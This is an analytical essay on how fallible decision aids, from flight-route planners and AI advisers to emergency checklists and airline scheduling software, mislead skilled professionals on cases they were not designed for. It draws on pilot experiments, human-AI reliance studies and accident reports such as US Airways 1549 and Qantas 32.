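The groups were small, and the researchers made many comparisons between them. For each of the four flights, they compared the final routes, the amount of exploration, and the use of four kinds of information. In about two dozen comparisons, about one would be expected to have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. The results from Case 1 are strong enough to remain convincing despite the number of comparisons. The result from Case 2 (p = 0.044) would be doubtful by itself, but some pilots' failure to check the winds is an obvious explanation for it.

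Because the flights came in a fixed order, pilots using the automatic version had already received two good recommendations from the program when they saw the bad one in Case 3. This may have made them more trusting. Any such effect is probably stronger in practice than in the experiment, since a dispatcher who has used a good planner for a year will have seen thousands of sound routes.

Layton, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*, call the testbed a "part-task simulation environment", meaning that it reproduces only part of the job. The pilots planned without having to fly an aircraft, persuade a controller or consult a colleague. Each case ended when the pilot announced his decision. One pilot who chose the western route to San Antonio added that he might have to change it later, depending on the weather. A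 real crew heading for the gap might also see it closing and turn away, so not every bad choice in the experiment would have led to a dangerous flight. But a real crew would have less time and more distractions.

Finally, the experiments tested only one poor recommendation, so the 40% describes how ten pilots responded to one route, in one weather pattern, on one kind of display. The number of pilots fooled might have ranged from none, for a cruder mistake such as a route straight through a storm, to almost all, for a subtler one. The experiments show that a bad recommendation can mislead competent professionals who look at alternatives, but not how often this would happen with a different program.

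Smith and colleagues judged every route the pilots chose in the other three cases to be acceptable. The pilots were also enthusiastic about the testbed, and one said that airline operations people would fight to keep it.

### When a fallible aid is worth using

The computer's suggestions helped on the flight to Joliet and seem to have done harm on the flight to San Antonio. Whether an airline should want such a program depends on how often each kind of flight comes up. The experiment can't show this, because one of its four flights was designed to be a bad fit for the program, and the share of such flights in normal service is presumably much lower.

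The trade-off itself is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of flights that fall outside the aid's designed cases. Let g be the average amount the aid saves on an ordinary flight, and h the average amount it costs on an ill-fitting one, both compared with planning without it. Over many flights, the average benefit per flight is

(1 − f) × g − f × h

This is positive when g is greater than f × (g + h), so the aid pays only while

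f < g / (g + h)

For example, if the aid saves 5 minutes on each ordinary flight (g) and loses the equivalent of 95 minutes on each ill-fitting one (h), the break-even share of ill-fitting flights is 5/100. The aid is worth having if fewer than one flight in 20 is a bad fit. When h is much larger than g, the break-even share is roughly g/h, so doubling h roughly halves it.

The pilots' choices give a rough idea of realistic values. On the flight to Joliet, 40% of the sketching-only pilots took a route that was about eight minutes longer, and none of the automatic-version pilots did. The suggestion therefore saved an average of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 minutes per pilot. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* gives a figure not far from this for a modern planning system, an average saving of 5.3 minutes when AI designs the route.

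For h, what counts is how many additional people the aid misleads. On the flight to San Antonio, 40% of the automatic-version pilots chose the gap, but so did 10% of the pilots who had no suggestion. The difference is 30%, so h is 0.3 times the cost of actually following the bad route. Nobody knows that cost, which would include delay, extra fuel, injuries and the chance of losing the aircraft. The table shows the break-even share for several invented values, all converted into minutes of delay:

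| Cost of following the bad route (minutes) | h (minutes) | Break-even share of ill-fitting flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 18 | 15% |
| 120 | 36 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The aid is worth having even if it fails quite often, provided a bad route only adds an hour or two in the air, but it has to fit almost every flight if a bad route can endanger the aircraft. The same calculation for the constraints version, with g at 2.4 minutes and h at 0.2 times the loss from the bad route, gives very similar results. On these figures, a computer that waits for a request is about as good as one that doesn't, although with ten pilots per group the figures could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

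The formula can also be used to estimate the value of a better design. Suppose that following a bad route loses the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, and that a display change reduces the additional share of misled pilots from 30% to 10%. Then h falls from 300 minutes to 100, and the break-even share rises from about 1% to about 3%. The airline could tolerate about three times as many ill-fitting flights, even if the program's routes did not improve.

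An airline can measure g within a few months by comparing flight times and fuel use, but f and h are much harder to measure. When a planner produces a bad route without any warning and the flight happens to go well, nobody has a reason to record a failure. The most expensive kind of failure may also be so rare that it has not happened yet.

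## How an early recommendation changes what people notice and consider

A designer who wants a bad recommendation to mislead fewer people needs to know how it misleads them. The most detailed evidence comes from the flight from Portland to Northbrook. No pilot chose a bad route, but most pilots who drew their own stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. Smith and colleagues traced the difference to a choice at a single waypoint.

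### The choice at one waypoint

The waypoint, DPR, lies on the northern detour. From there a pilot can stay well north of the storm or start turning south toward Northbrook. The computer's route turned south, which saves fuel but takes the plane close to the storm's forecast position.

Pilots with the sketching-only version had to click on the next waypoint after DPR, which made them look closely at that part of the map. They saw how little room the southern turn left, and this led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One pilot imagined the storm moving north and new thunderstorms appearing, and decided to see how much farther north he could go.

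The pilots in the other two groups received a finished route. Eighteen of these 20 pilots judged it on the map of the whole United States and concluded that it looked fine. One of them checked the arrival time and fuel, found that the flight would be shorter and leave plenty of fuel, and chose the route. Nothing he said suggests that he considered that the forecast might be wrong.

The groups had looked at much the same weather information. Nine or ten pilots in each group displayed the radar, and eight or nine displayed the fronts, so the computer's suggestion didn't stop pilots from consulting the weather. Most of the constraints group also displayed the airways but still took the computer's route. They apparently had no reason to compare the two ways onward from DPR.

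Smith and colleagues conclude that the suggestion affected how pilots generated and evaluated options. A pilot who draws a route has to judge each part as he goes along, while one who receives a route can judge it as a whole, at whatever scale the screen shows it. Six of the ten sketching-only pilots worked out more than one specific route, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups (p < 0.014).

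This account relies partly on what the pilots said aloud, and a pilot may think of a risk without mentioning it. But their choices fit what they said, because the pilots who talked about the forecast being wrong also flew farther from the storm.

### Checking a bad route and keeping it

Layton and colleagues included the flight to San Antonio to test whether automatic suggestions would draw pilots into "the computer's 'world'", where forecasts are always right. One pilot with the automatic version compared the suggested eastern route with the original before looking at any weather. He then examined the weather and sketched a western route, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the route. He accepted the computer's route instead.

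Several pilots in this group did the same. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option as soon as it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other merits. These pilots were seriously considering only two routes, so once they discarded the western one, they were left with the eastern one.

The displays also biased the comparison toward the eastern route. The program had picked that route because the forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation along it, so checking it against the same forecast was bound to confirm the choice. The screen showed the western route's weakness as a turbulence rating, but no display showed the eastern route's weakness, which was that the forecast might be wrong. A pilot could carefully compare everything the program displayed about the two routes and still prefer the worse one.

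One pilot in the constraints group could see both routes and found the same turbulence in the west. He kept the western route as an option, raised the altitude of the affected leg to avoid the turbulence, and tried to find out what was causing it. He then spent a long time studying how the weather was developing and chose the western route.

### The dispute over "overreliance"

Smith and colleagues describe "overreliant" and "overtrusting" as "rather shallow labels". Calling the pilots who accepted the eastern route overreliant on the computer only restates that they accepted bad advice. It doesn't identify where their thinking went wrong, so it is little help to a designer. It also doesn't explain why the same program reduced exploration on one flight and apparently increased it on another.

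In later work, Smith looked for explanations in attention, perception, memory and problem solving. The pilots' behavior can be sorted in the same way:

- **Attention:** A finished route came with totals for time and fuel, and some pilots checked those and little else.
- **Perception:** On a national map, a route that passes close to a storm can look comfortably clear of it.
- **Memory:** Pilots who chose the gap used what they knew about such storms only in the debriefing.
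- **Problem solving:** Elimination by aspects removed the better route from consideration.

These problems call for different design changes. For example, enlarging the map where a route passes near a storm might help a pilot see how close the two are, but it would not help a pilot who has already ruled out the alternative because of turbulence.

Researchers still use the term "over-reliance", partly because they can define it in a measurable way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it as switching from a correct initial decision to wrong advice from an AI. If the initial decision and the advice agree, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI, because they may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

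By this definition, nobody can say how many of the four pilots in the automatic group over-relied on the computer, because they saw its route before forming their own view, and one of the ten pilots who received no suggestion also went east. An experimenter could solve this by asking for a decision before showing the advice. But then the participants would first study the case on their own, which an early recommendation may prevent.

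The definition is therefore useful for counting errors when the advice comes second. It doesn't explain those errors, and it doesn't apply to an aid that presents its answer along with the problem.

### Anchoring, effort and trust

Several more general explanations compete with the one that Smith and colleagues give. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Why people accept bad advice | Prediction |
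| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | They start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little | Final choices stay close to the recommendation |
| Saving effort | Accepting a plan is less work than making one | People with a recommendation explore less and decide faster |
| Reasonable trust | The source is usually right | People accept less when they know that the source is unreliable or leaves something out |

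If the main effect is on what people notice, a display should be able to bias them even when it recommends nothing.

A more recent experiment helps separate these explanations. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 airline pilots to choose diversion airports in a flight simulator. In the last of three scenarios, a power outage closes Hamburg about an hour before landing. The system recommends Hanover, the usual alternate, but doesn't take traffic into account, and many other flights bound for Hamburg will also divert there.

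Eight pilots used each version of the system. All versions had a table of airports with their weather, runways and fuel figures. One version added recommendations once the emergency had begun. Another gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems in yellow and red throughout the flight, and a third combined the two. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

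| Version | Chose Hanover |
| --- | --- |
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations group differed significantly from the table-only group (one-sided p = 0.02), but with eight pilots per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The other two versions did not differ significantly from the table alone.

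#### Saving effort

Effort explains the results for the Northbrook flight fairly well, since pilots who received a route tried fewer others, but it doesn't explain those for the San Antonio flight, where the automatic group explored the most.

Zhang and colleagues' results on decision time are also mixed. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than pilots with only the table (p = 0.066). In the Hamburg scenario, where there was no hurry, decision times did not detectably differ between the versions (p = 0.66). The pilots with recommendations were much more likely to overlook the traffic in that scenario, even though they don't seem to have spent less time on the decision.

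Effort may still matter in a narrower sense. Comparing the columns of a table is easier than thinking of a factor the table leaves out, and a pilot can spend several minutes on the comparison.

#### Anchoring

Anchoring fits some of the Hamburg results. Five of the eight pilots in the recommendations group started from the system's suggestions, and all five chose Hanover. The other three began with their own options, and two of them thought of the traffic. But these three chose to set the suggestions aside, so they may already have been more careful pilots.

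The effect of the red highlights is harder to explain as anchoring on a recommendation. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but its runways were slightly wet and the system marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table described the wet runways as uncritical or didn't mention them. Many pilots with highlights also considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore. One of them, who had no recommendation, said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

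Anchoring in the strict sense also doesn't fit the flight to San Antonio well. The pilots drew a completely different route and then discarded it, rather than making small adjustments to the computer's route.

#### Reasonable trust

It makes sense to accept advice from a source that is nearly always right, and experiments show that people adjust to a source's record. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct. They improved steadily with practice, even when the experimenters reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for producing diagrams, with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the tool less.

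*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which trust in a system's suggestions may have led to errors. The 27 radiologists first received ten correct suggestions, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Their larger drop is consistent with reasonable trust, since beginners have more reason to defer to a system that seems good.

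Other results are hard to reconcile with it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues told their pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to consider whatever they would on a real flight. A pilot who trusted the system only as far as that warning justified would still have thought about traffic at Hanover.

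People who learn a source's overall record also don't learn which of its answers are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answer after each round adjusted to the AI's accuracy. But they showed no "truth advantage", meaning correct advice was no more persuasive than incorrect advice. Someone who has learned that a planner is right 99 times out of 100 will be inclined to accept the one bad plan too.

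Trust therefore probably affects how readily people accept recommendations in general. Whether they catch a particular bad one depends more on whether something prompts them to think of the missing factor, and Smith and colleagues' account explains that part best.

### AI advice on cases it handles badly

Experimenters rarely test how people use an AI system on cases outside its training data. More often, they plant wrong answers or select cases where the model is wrong or unsure. These experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but they may leave out clues that a truly unfamiliar case would offer, such as an odd-looking image.

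*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested the effect of misleading advice on two tasks. Accuracy fell from a baseline of 51% to 34% among nonexperts judging art, and from 51% to 44% among professionals judging skin conditions. The tasks differed, so the smaller loss doesn't prove that expertise protected the professionals.

The professionals resisted bad advice well. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the art participants. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art participants. Much of their resistance may have been a general reluctance to change their minds. In the art task, participants who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (correlation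 −0.42).

In another part of the same research, the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through the task. Performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered. A dispatcher would experience something similar if a reliable planner entered a period of weather it couldn't handle, but in actual use that period might cover only a single flight, leaving the dispatcher no time to adapt.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 12.7). The two answers therefore did little to help people on the questions where they most needed to outperform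 the AI.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger study, which collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks from six domains. People who had AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy went up.

The user can also create the mismatch. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators performed ultrasound scans on the same five patients with an AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the angle and pressure of the probe can change the image the software receives. The operators' biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% afterwards. These figures are rough because the experiment had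 only five patients, but they illustrate how a tool can receive unfamiliar inputs in an ordinary examination.

### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is to have the aid explain its advice, so that users can recognize bad reasoning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four interfaces that differed in how much they showed of the basis for the AI's advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials. With the richer interfaces, people followed correct advice more often, but for each percentage point they gained there, they lost about 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice. They were mostly just agreeing with the AI more. (The change on trials where the AI was wrong was small enough to be due to chance.)

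This can still improve average accuracy. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases, each extra point of agreement with correct advice changes overall accuracy by

a − 0.88 × (1 − a)

When *a* is 75%, the gain is 0.53 points. If people respond in the same way, the gain disappears when *a* falls to about 47% and becomes a loss of 0.32 points at 30%. An airline could find that a richer display helped in tests on ordinary flights, even though the same display made decisions worse on flights outside the aid's designed cases. The arithmetic also shows how participants in Shi and colleagues' study could become more accurate while correcting fewer errors.

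*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations on cases unlike a model's training data, but the judges were two language models, so the results may not apply to people. With written explanations, the judges' accuracy rose from 95% to 98% on ordinary cases but fell from 30% to 15% on unfamiliar ones. One judge almost never detected that a prediction for an unfamiliar case was unreliable.

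Explanations have helped more when the AI could detect its own uncertainty. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent that described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Performance fell when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed explanations were particularly helpful in those scenarios. This is encouraging for declared mismatches, but in a silent one, such as a storm forecast that the planner treats as fact, the program has no uncertainty to report.

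*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares how different types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and user preference in a spaceflight simulator. These measures only indirectly indicate whether an explanation helps people notice a bad recommendation, since it can raise average performance or trust without doing so.

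An explanation also relies on the same inputs as the advice. An accurate explanation of why the system chose Hanover could list its weather, runways and the fuel remaining on arrival, but still omit traffic. The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed seem to have understood this. Only three of the 32 asked why the system had made a particular recommendation, while 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures took into account.

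Stating what the aid leaves out would answer that question more directly than a justification would. Pilots received a general warning before the Hamburg scenario, but six of the eight in the recommendations group still overlooked the traffic. A more specific notice, such as "traffic at Hanover not included", might work better if it appeared next to the recommendation. Designers can write such a notice only for factors they know they left out.

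## Checklists and airline software in unforeseen events

Airbus wrote a checklist for the loss of both engines above 20,000 feet, without realizing that it had left out failures at low altitude. On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549 lost almost all its thrust at about 3,000 feet, and the crew used that checklist because the handbook had nothing closer. Accidents like this one test a procedure on a case that nobody picked in advance, whereas the researchers in the flight-planning experiments chose the hard case themselves.

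### US Airways 1549

The Airbus A320 had just taken off from New York's LaGuardia Airport when it flew into a flock of Canada geese. According to the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), Airbus had chosen the 20,000-foot assumption because airliners spend most of their flying time at high altitude, so a double engine failure is most likely to happen there. Airbus had not considered writing a low-altitude version of the checklist.

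But altitude also determines how much time the crew has. The checklist gives an average descent rate of 1,600 feet per minute for a glide, so a crew starting from 20,000 feet has about 12.5 minutes. Flight 1549 peaked at about 3,060 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, and came down on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after it hit the geese. The first part of the checklist includes three 30-second waits, which take up 12% of a 12.5-minute glide but more than 40% of the time this crew had.

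| Part of the checklist | Purpose | How far the crew got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Restart the engines | Ninth of 15 listed steps |
| 2 | Fly on after a restart, or glide at the best speed without one | Not started |
| 3 | Prepare for a forced landing or a landing on water | Not started |

The crew therefore never reached the part of the checklist that best fitted their situation. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, but they had never stopped burning fuel, and the birds had damaged them too badly for the pilots to restore thrust. No instrument showed the crew this. The checklist also called for 300 knots to help the restart, but the plane was too low to reach that speed.

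The order of the steps caused another problem. The eleventh step is to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, once the aircraft is below 25,000 feet. Flight 1549 was below that altitude from the beginning, but the step still came after the restart attempts. The captain started the unit immediately instead of waiting for the checklist. The NTSB considers this critical because it guaranteed electrical power and preserved the flight computers' stall protection.

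The engine checklist was so long partly because Airbus had tried to improve it. Crews had reported difficulty jumping between procedures, so in 2005 Airbus moved the steps for landing on water into the engine checklist. Pilots then needed only one document, but it ran to three pages. The merged version also omitted two steps that turned off ground-proximity and terrain alerts, although the separate checklist for landing on water included them. On flight 1549, ground-proximity warnings blocked the low-speed warning while the aircraft was flying more slowly than the captain intended. The low speed contributed to a hard touchdown and fuselage damage. Including the two steps would not have helped this crew, because they did not reach that part of the checklist.

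US Airways trained its pilots on the same assumption about altitude. In the simulator, the double engine failure began at 25,000 feet and the exercise ended once the crew restarted one engine, usually at 8,000 to 10,000 feet. None of the other A320 operators the investigators asked practiced the failure at low altitude either. The first officer had just completed the training, which helped him find the right page quickly but did not cover what the page left out.

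At the public hearing, a NASA specialist suggested adding "gates" to checklists, such as "if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet, then go to step 27". Gates prompt the crew to check whether they are still in the right part of the procedure. The designer still has to choose the threshold. The 3,000 feet was only an example, but flight 1549 at its highest point was about 60 feet too high to meet that condition.

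The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for a double failure at low altitude, and that the FAA develop guidelines on the order, length and completion time of emergency checklists. The NTSB already had the example of Swissair flight 111, whose crew in 1998 tried to use a smoke checklist that would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to finish. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire.

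### Qantas 32

For most failures, an Airbus crew follows procedures on a screen rather than in a printed handbook. The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, detects a fault and displays the steps for dealing with it. If there are several faults, it shows the most important procedure first. The crew is supposed to finish each procedure before starting the next, unless a more urgent one interrupts.

On November 4, 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris tore through the left wing and damaged wiring. The Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), found that the damage exceeded what the official guidance for aircraft designers had modeled. Several fragments flew in different directions and hit systems meant to back each other up.

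ECAM then displayed a long series of messages about the engines, hydraulics, electrical supply, fuel, brakes and flight controls. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to circle near the airport while they worked through the list. They told controllers they needed about 30 minutes, but working through the list took about 50.

Early on, the crew doubted the ECAM messages. The damage was on the side of the aircraft that housed the green hydraulic system, but ECAM also reported faults in the yellow system, which the engines on the other wing powered. The crew checked the engine and hydraulic displays for an explanation, discussed what they saw, and decided that ECAM was probably working. Airbus later confirmed that every message matched the aircraft's actual condition, so dismissing the odd-looking ones would have meant rejecting good advice.

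However, the crew did not follow every instruction. They began one fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure, but did not start others because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. At one point the fuel display stayed on the screen for eight minutes while they tried to understand it. Meanwhile, the second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw a trail of leaking fuel about half a meter wide. He got this information from outside the system whose advice the crew was judging, which pilots in the flight-planning experiments could not do.

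#### The landing-distance calculation

The crew also had software to calculate how much runway they needed. They entered the weather, nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes heavier. The software returned "no result" because the distance it had calculated was longer than the runway. When they entered the actual weight, the software calculated that they could land with 100 meters to spare.

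A heavier aircraft normally needs more runway. The software calculated the opposite because of how its designers had added a safety margin for variations in pilots' technique. At or below the maximum landing weight, the program applied the margin separately to each failed system, so nine failures meant nine margins. Above that weight, it applied the margin only once. If each margin were 10% (an invented figure), nine of them multiplied together would increase the distance by a factor of about 2.36, and a single one by a factor of 1.1.

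With one or two failures, perhaps nobody would have noticed the difference. The ATSB warned that the software's fault could lead a crew to delay landing or divert to another airport when it was safe to land, and Airbus then changed the software. The planner that found a worse route under stricter weather limits had a similar fault.

The second calculation was close to what happened. The aircraft stopped about 150 meters from the end of the 4,000-meter runway. The captain had not used maximum braking throughout, and Airbus later calculated that doing so could have stopped the aircraft in 2,300 meters.

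Five pilots were in the cockpit, three more than usual. The investigators thought that the captain and first officer alone would probably have responded in a similar way, but might have needed longer or dropped less important tasks. The crew of flight 1549 could not have taken longer, so the contrast between the two flights is weak evidence about whether a screen is better than paper.

### Counting the failures and the successes

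Everyone on both flights survived, but that is a poor measure of how well the procedures worked. The NTSB attributes survival on flight 1549 partly to the crew's decisions and to rescuers who were close by. It also mentions luck, in that the aircraft carried equipment for long flights over water, including slides that doubled as rafts, although it was not required to on this flight.

Investigators used a simulator to test whether flight 1549 could have returned to an airport. Pilots who turned back immediately after the bird strike succeeded in 8 of 15 usable runs, but they knew the bird strike was coming. In the one run with a 35-second delay for recognizing the problem and deciding what to do, the pilot failed. The NTSB did not run a similar test of a checklist written for low altitude. It concluded that the crew would have been more likely to complete such a checklist, which is plausible,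 but nobody knows how much difference that would have made to the landing.

It is even harder to establish how often checklists prevent harm, because when a crew follows a checklist for a hydraulic leak and lands normally, there is usually no accident to investigate. Suppose crews use a checklist 10,000 times, it fits the situation badly ten times, and two of those ten cases end in accidents. Accident reports would show two failures and no successes, although the checklist suited 99.9% of the cases. They would also omit the eight bad fits from which crews recovered.

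Even a thorough investigation can lack evidence about a crew's reasoning. The Qantas cockpit recorder stored only two hours of sound. Because the aircraft's systems kept running on the ground, the recorder overwrote the engine failure and the crew's discussion of the ECAM messages. The ATSB reconstructed the sequence of events from computer data and the pilots' recollections.

### Rehearsed emergencies in an unfamiliar form

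In 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a study of how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots handled emergencies in a realistic simulator. The pilots had practiced these emergencies in training. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies appeared in their usual form, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same kinds of emergency appeared in ways they had not met before.

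The three events were an aerodynamic stall, wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the performance measures, including response time, altitude lost, errors, and the share of successful recoveries. Pilots took longer to respond to the surprising events and carried out the procedures less correctly.

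The same pilots had handled the familiar versions well, so they probably knew the correct responses. Geven attributes their difficulty to standard drills, where pilots know which emergency is coming and so practice the response but not how to recognize the emergency. A checklist has the same limitation, since a crew has to identify the problem before they can turn to the right page.

The review offers a different possibility, which is that surprise or startle itself impaired the pilots. The unfamiliar events were both unexpected and different in form, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. They lead to different predictions. If recognition is the problem, a pilot who knows that some emergency is about to happen should still have trouble identifying an unusual version of it. If surprise is the problem, a warning should remove most of the difficulty. (Researchers have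 since tested whether less predictable training helps.)

The experiment tested only 18 pilots, so it gives only a rough estimate of the training's reliability. Even when all 18 succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 82%. Still, an airline that tested its pilots only on the usual form of each emergency would have concluded that all of them were ready.

### Crew scheduling at Southwest and Delta

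Airlines also depend on software when something goes wrong across their whole network. If an airline cancels a flight, its pilots and flight attendants may be in the wrong city for their next one. Software proposes new assignments that stay within the legal limits on working hours. Two large disruptions in the United States are often described as failures of such software, but only one clearly involves a situation the software wasn't designed to handle.

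In late December 2022, during a severe winter storm, Southwest Airlines canceled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. Its managers said the crew software had worked as designed, but was designed to handle upcoming assignments. Cancellations came so fast that many assignments needing repair were already in the past. Staff had to match crews with aircraft by hand, and further cancellations kept undoing their work.

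The pilots' union told a Senate committee in February 2023 that it had warned the company about its scheduling systems for years. This makes the breakdown look more foreseeable, though it does not contradict the managers' technical explanation. Both the union and the managers had an interest in how the public understood the event. The main official action was a $140 million penalty, which the US Department of Transportation announced in December 2023 for inadequate customer assistance, late notifications and slow refunds. The penalty did not settle the matter because it concerned the treatment of passengers.

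If Southwest's account is right, an overload pushed the software outside its designed cases. More computing power would have helped it work through a long queue, but would not have enabled it to handle assignments already in the past.

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta said one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes that followed the shutdown. CrowdStrike and Microsoft disputed Delta's account of why its recovery took so long, and Delta and CrowdStrike went to court.

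The outage itself was not a case of brittleness, because a crashed computer gives no advice. Delta's description of the following days suggests a backlog, and Delta did not report that the tool proposed poor assignments. In both disruptions, staff could see that the software was not keeping up.

### Route suggestions at Alaska Airlines

Alaska Airlines was the first airline to use Flyways, an AI program that suggests routes to dispatchers. Karen Kwon, writing in *Aerospace America*, describes how it came about. The founders of the startup Airspace Intelligence visited the airline's operations center in 2018 and found dispatchers collecting weather and traffic information from many websites. Each dispatcher typically planned about 20 flights. Flyways puts this information on one screen and alerts the dispatcher when it finds a possible improvement, such as a small route change that gives a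 better wind and saves seven minutes.

Flyways learns from past weather, air traffic and dispatchers' decisions. Its suggestions appear while the dispatcher plans the route, as they did in the automatic version of Smith's testbed. If the dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, Flyways asks for the reason, such as weather or a route too close to an area the aircraft should avoid. These reasons could help the developers find factors they left out.

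During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions. This shows that they did not simply approve everything. It doesn't show whether they turned down the right ones. Suppose that Flyways made 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 were sound and 100 were poor. Three very different groups of dispatchers could all accept 320 of them:

| Invented group | Sound suggestions accepted | Poor suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate |
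| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizes every poor suggestion | 320 | 0 | 32% |
| Accepts without regard to quality | 288 | 32 | 32% |
| Accepts every poor suggestion | 220 | 100 | 32% |

The first group is an excellent safeguard, while the third is worse than choosing at random. An airline that saw only the acceptance rate could not tell them apart. If the rate rose to 50%, the airline also could not tell whether the program had improved or the dispatchers had started checking less.

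When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, the aircraft flies another route, so the airline can only estimate from its flight records how the suggested one would have turned out. When a dispatcher accepts a risky suggestion and the flight happens to go well, the program may learn from that acceptance and become more likely to suggest similar routes. Kwon reports that the developers filter some of the data, but they do so to keep the program from merely imitating dispatchers, not to prevent this effect.

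The airline calculates that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight from January to September 2022, about half the 5.3 minutes that Popular Science reported. Both figures are averages, so they are a poor measure of rare bad routes. Phillip Buckendorf, the startup's chief executive, says that people are good at "judging the situation" and that Flyways needs no additional FAA oversight because they remain in the loop, although the pilots who chose the gap between two storms were also in the loop.

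Akhtar, a flight operations supervisor in Qatar, notes in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that there is little evidence on how dispatchers use AI predictions when they release flights. Akhtar also asks whether AI recommendations might anchor a dispatcher's first assessment of a situation.

An airline could find out whether its dispatchers reject the right Flyways suggestions by having experienced colleagues review a random sample of accepted and rejected ones. The reviewers would need to plan each flight from the original weather information before seeing the suggestion, because it might mislead them too. Poor suggestions may be so rare that a random sample contains almost none, so the airline would also have to include flights on which it knew Flyways did badly.

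## Adjusting a play or a plan to the situation

A dispatcher who dislikes a suggestion from Flyways can dismiss it and plan another route. Some aids also let the operator change what the computer is looking for and ask again. With plays, this is called play tailoring, in which the operator changes a play's settings, steps or division of tasks to suit the situation.

Tailoring a play could reduce brittleness while keeping the speed of a prepared plan. The play only has to come close to what the situation needs, because the operator can adjust it to fit. But the operator first has to notice the mismatch, and the play needs a setting that can correct it.

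### Calling and adjusting a play

In NASA's ground station, operators used its diversion planner, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, to tailor a play. NASA developed the planner from an earlier tool for emergency landings. It collects information on weather, terrain, runways and the aircraft's condition. It then rates possible airports on several factors and combines each airport's ratings into one score.

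Brandt and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a medical emergency on board:

1. An alert or a radio call tells the operator about the problem. If the aircraft needs to divert, the operator calls the Medical Emergency play.
2. The play starts the planner with preset weights that favor medical care near the airport and an early arrival.
3. The planner ranks the airports. A table shows how each one does on each factor, and sliders above the table show the weights.
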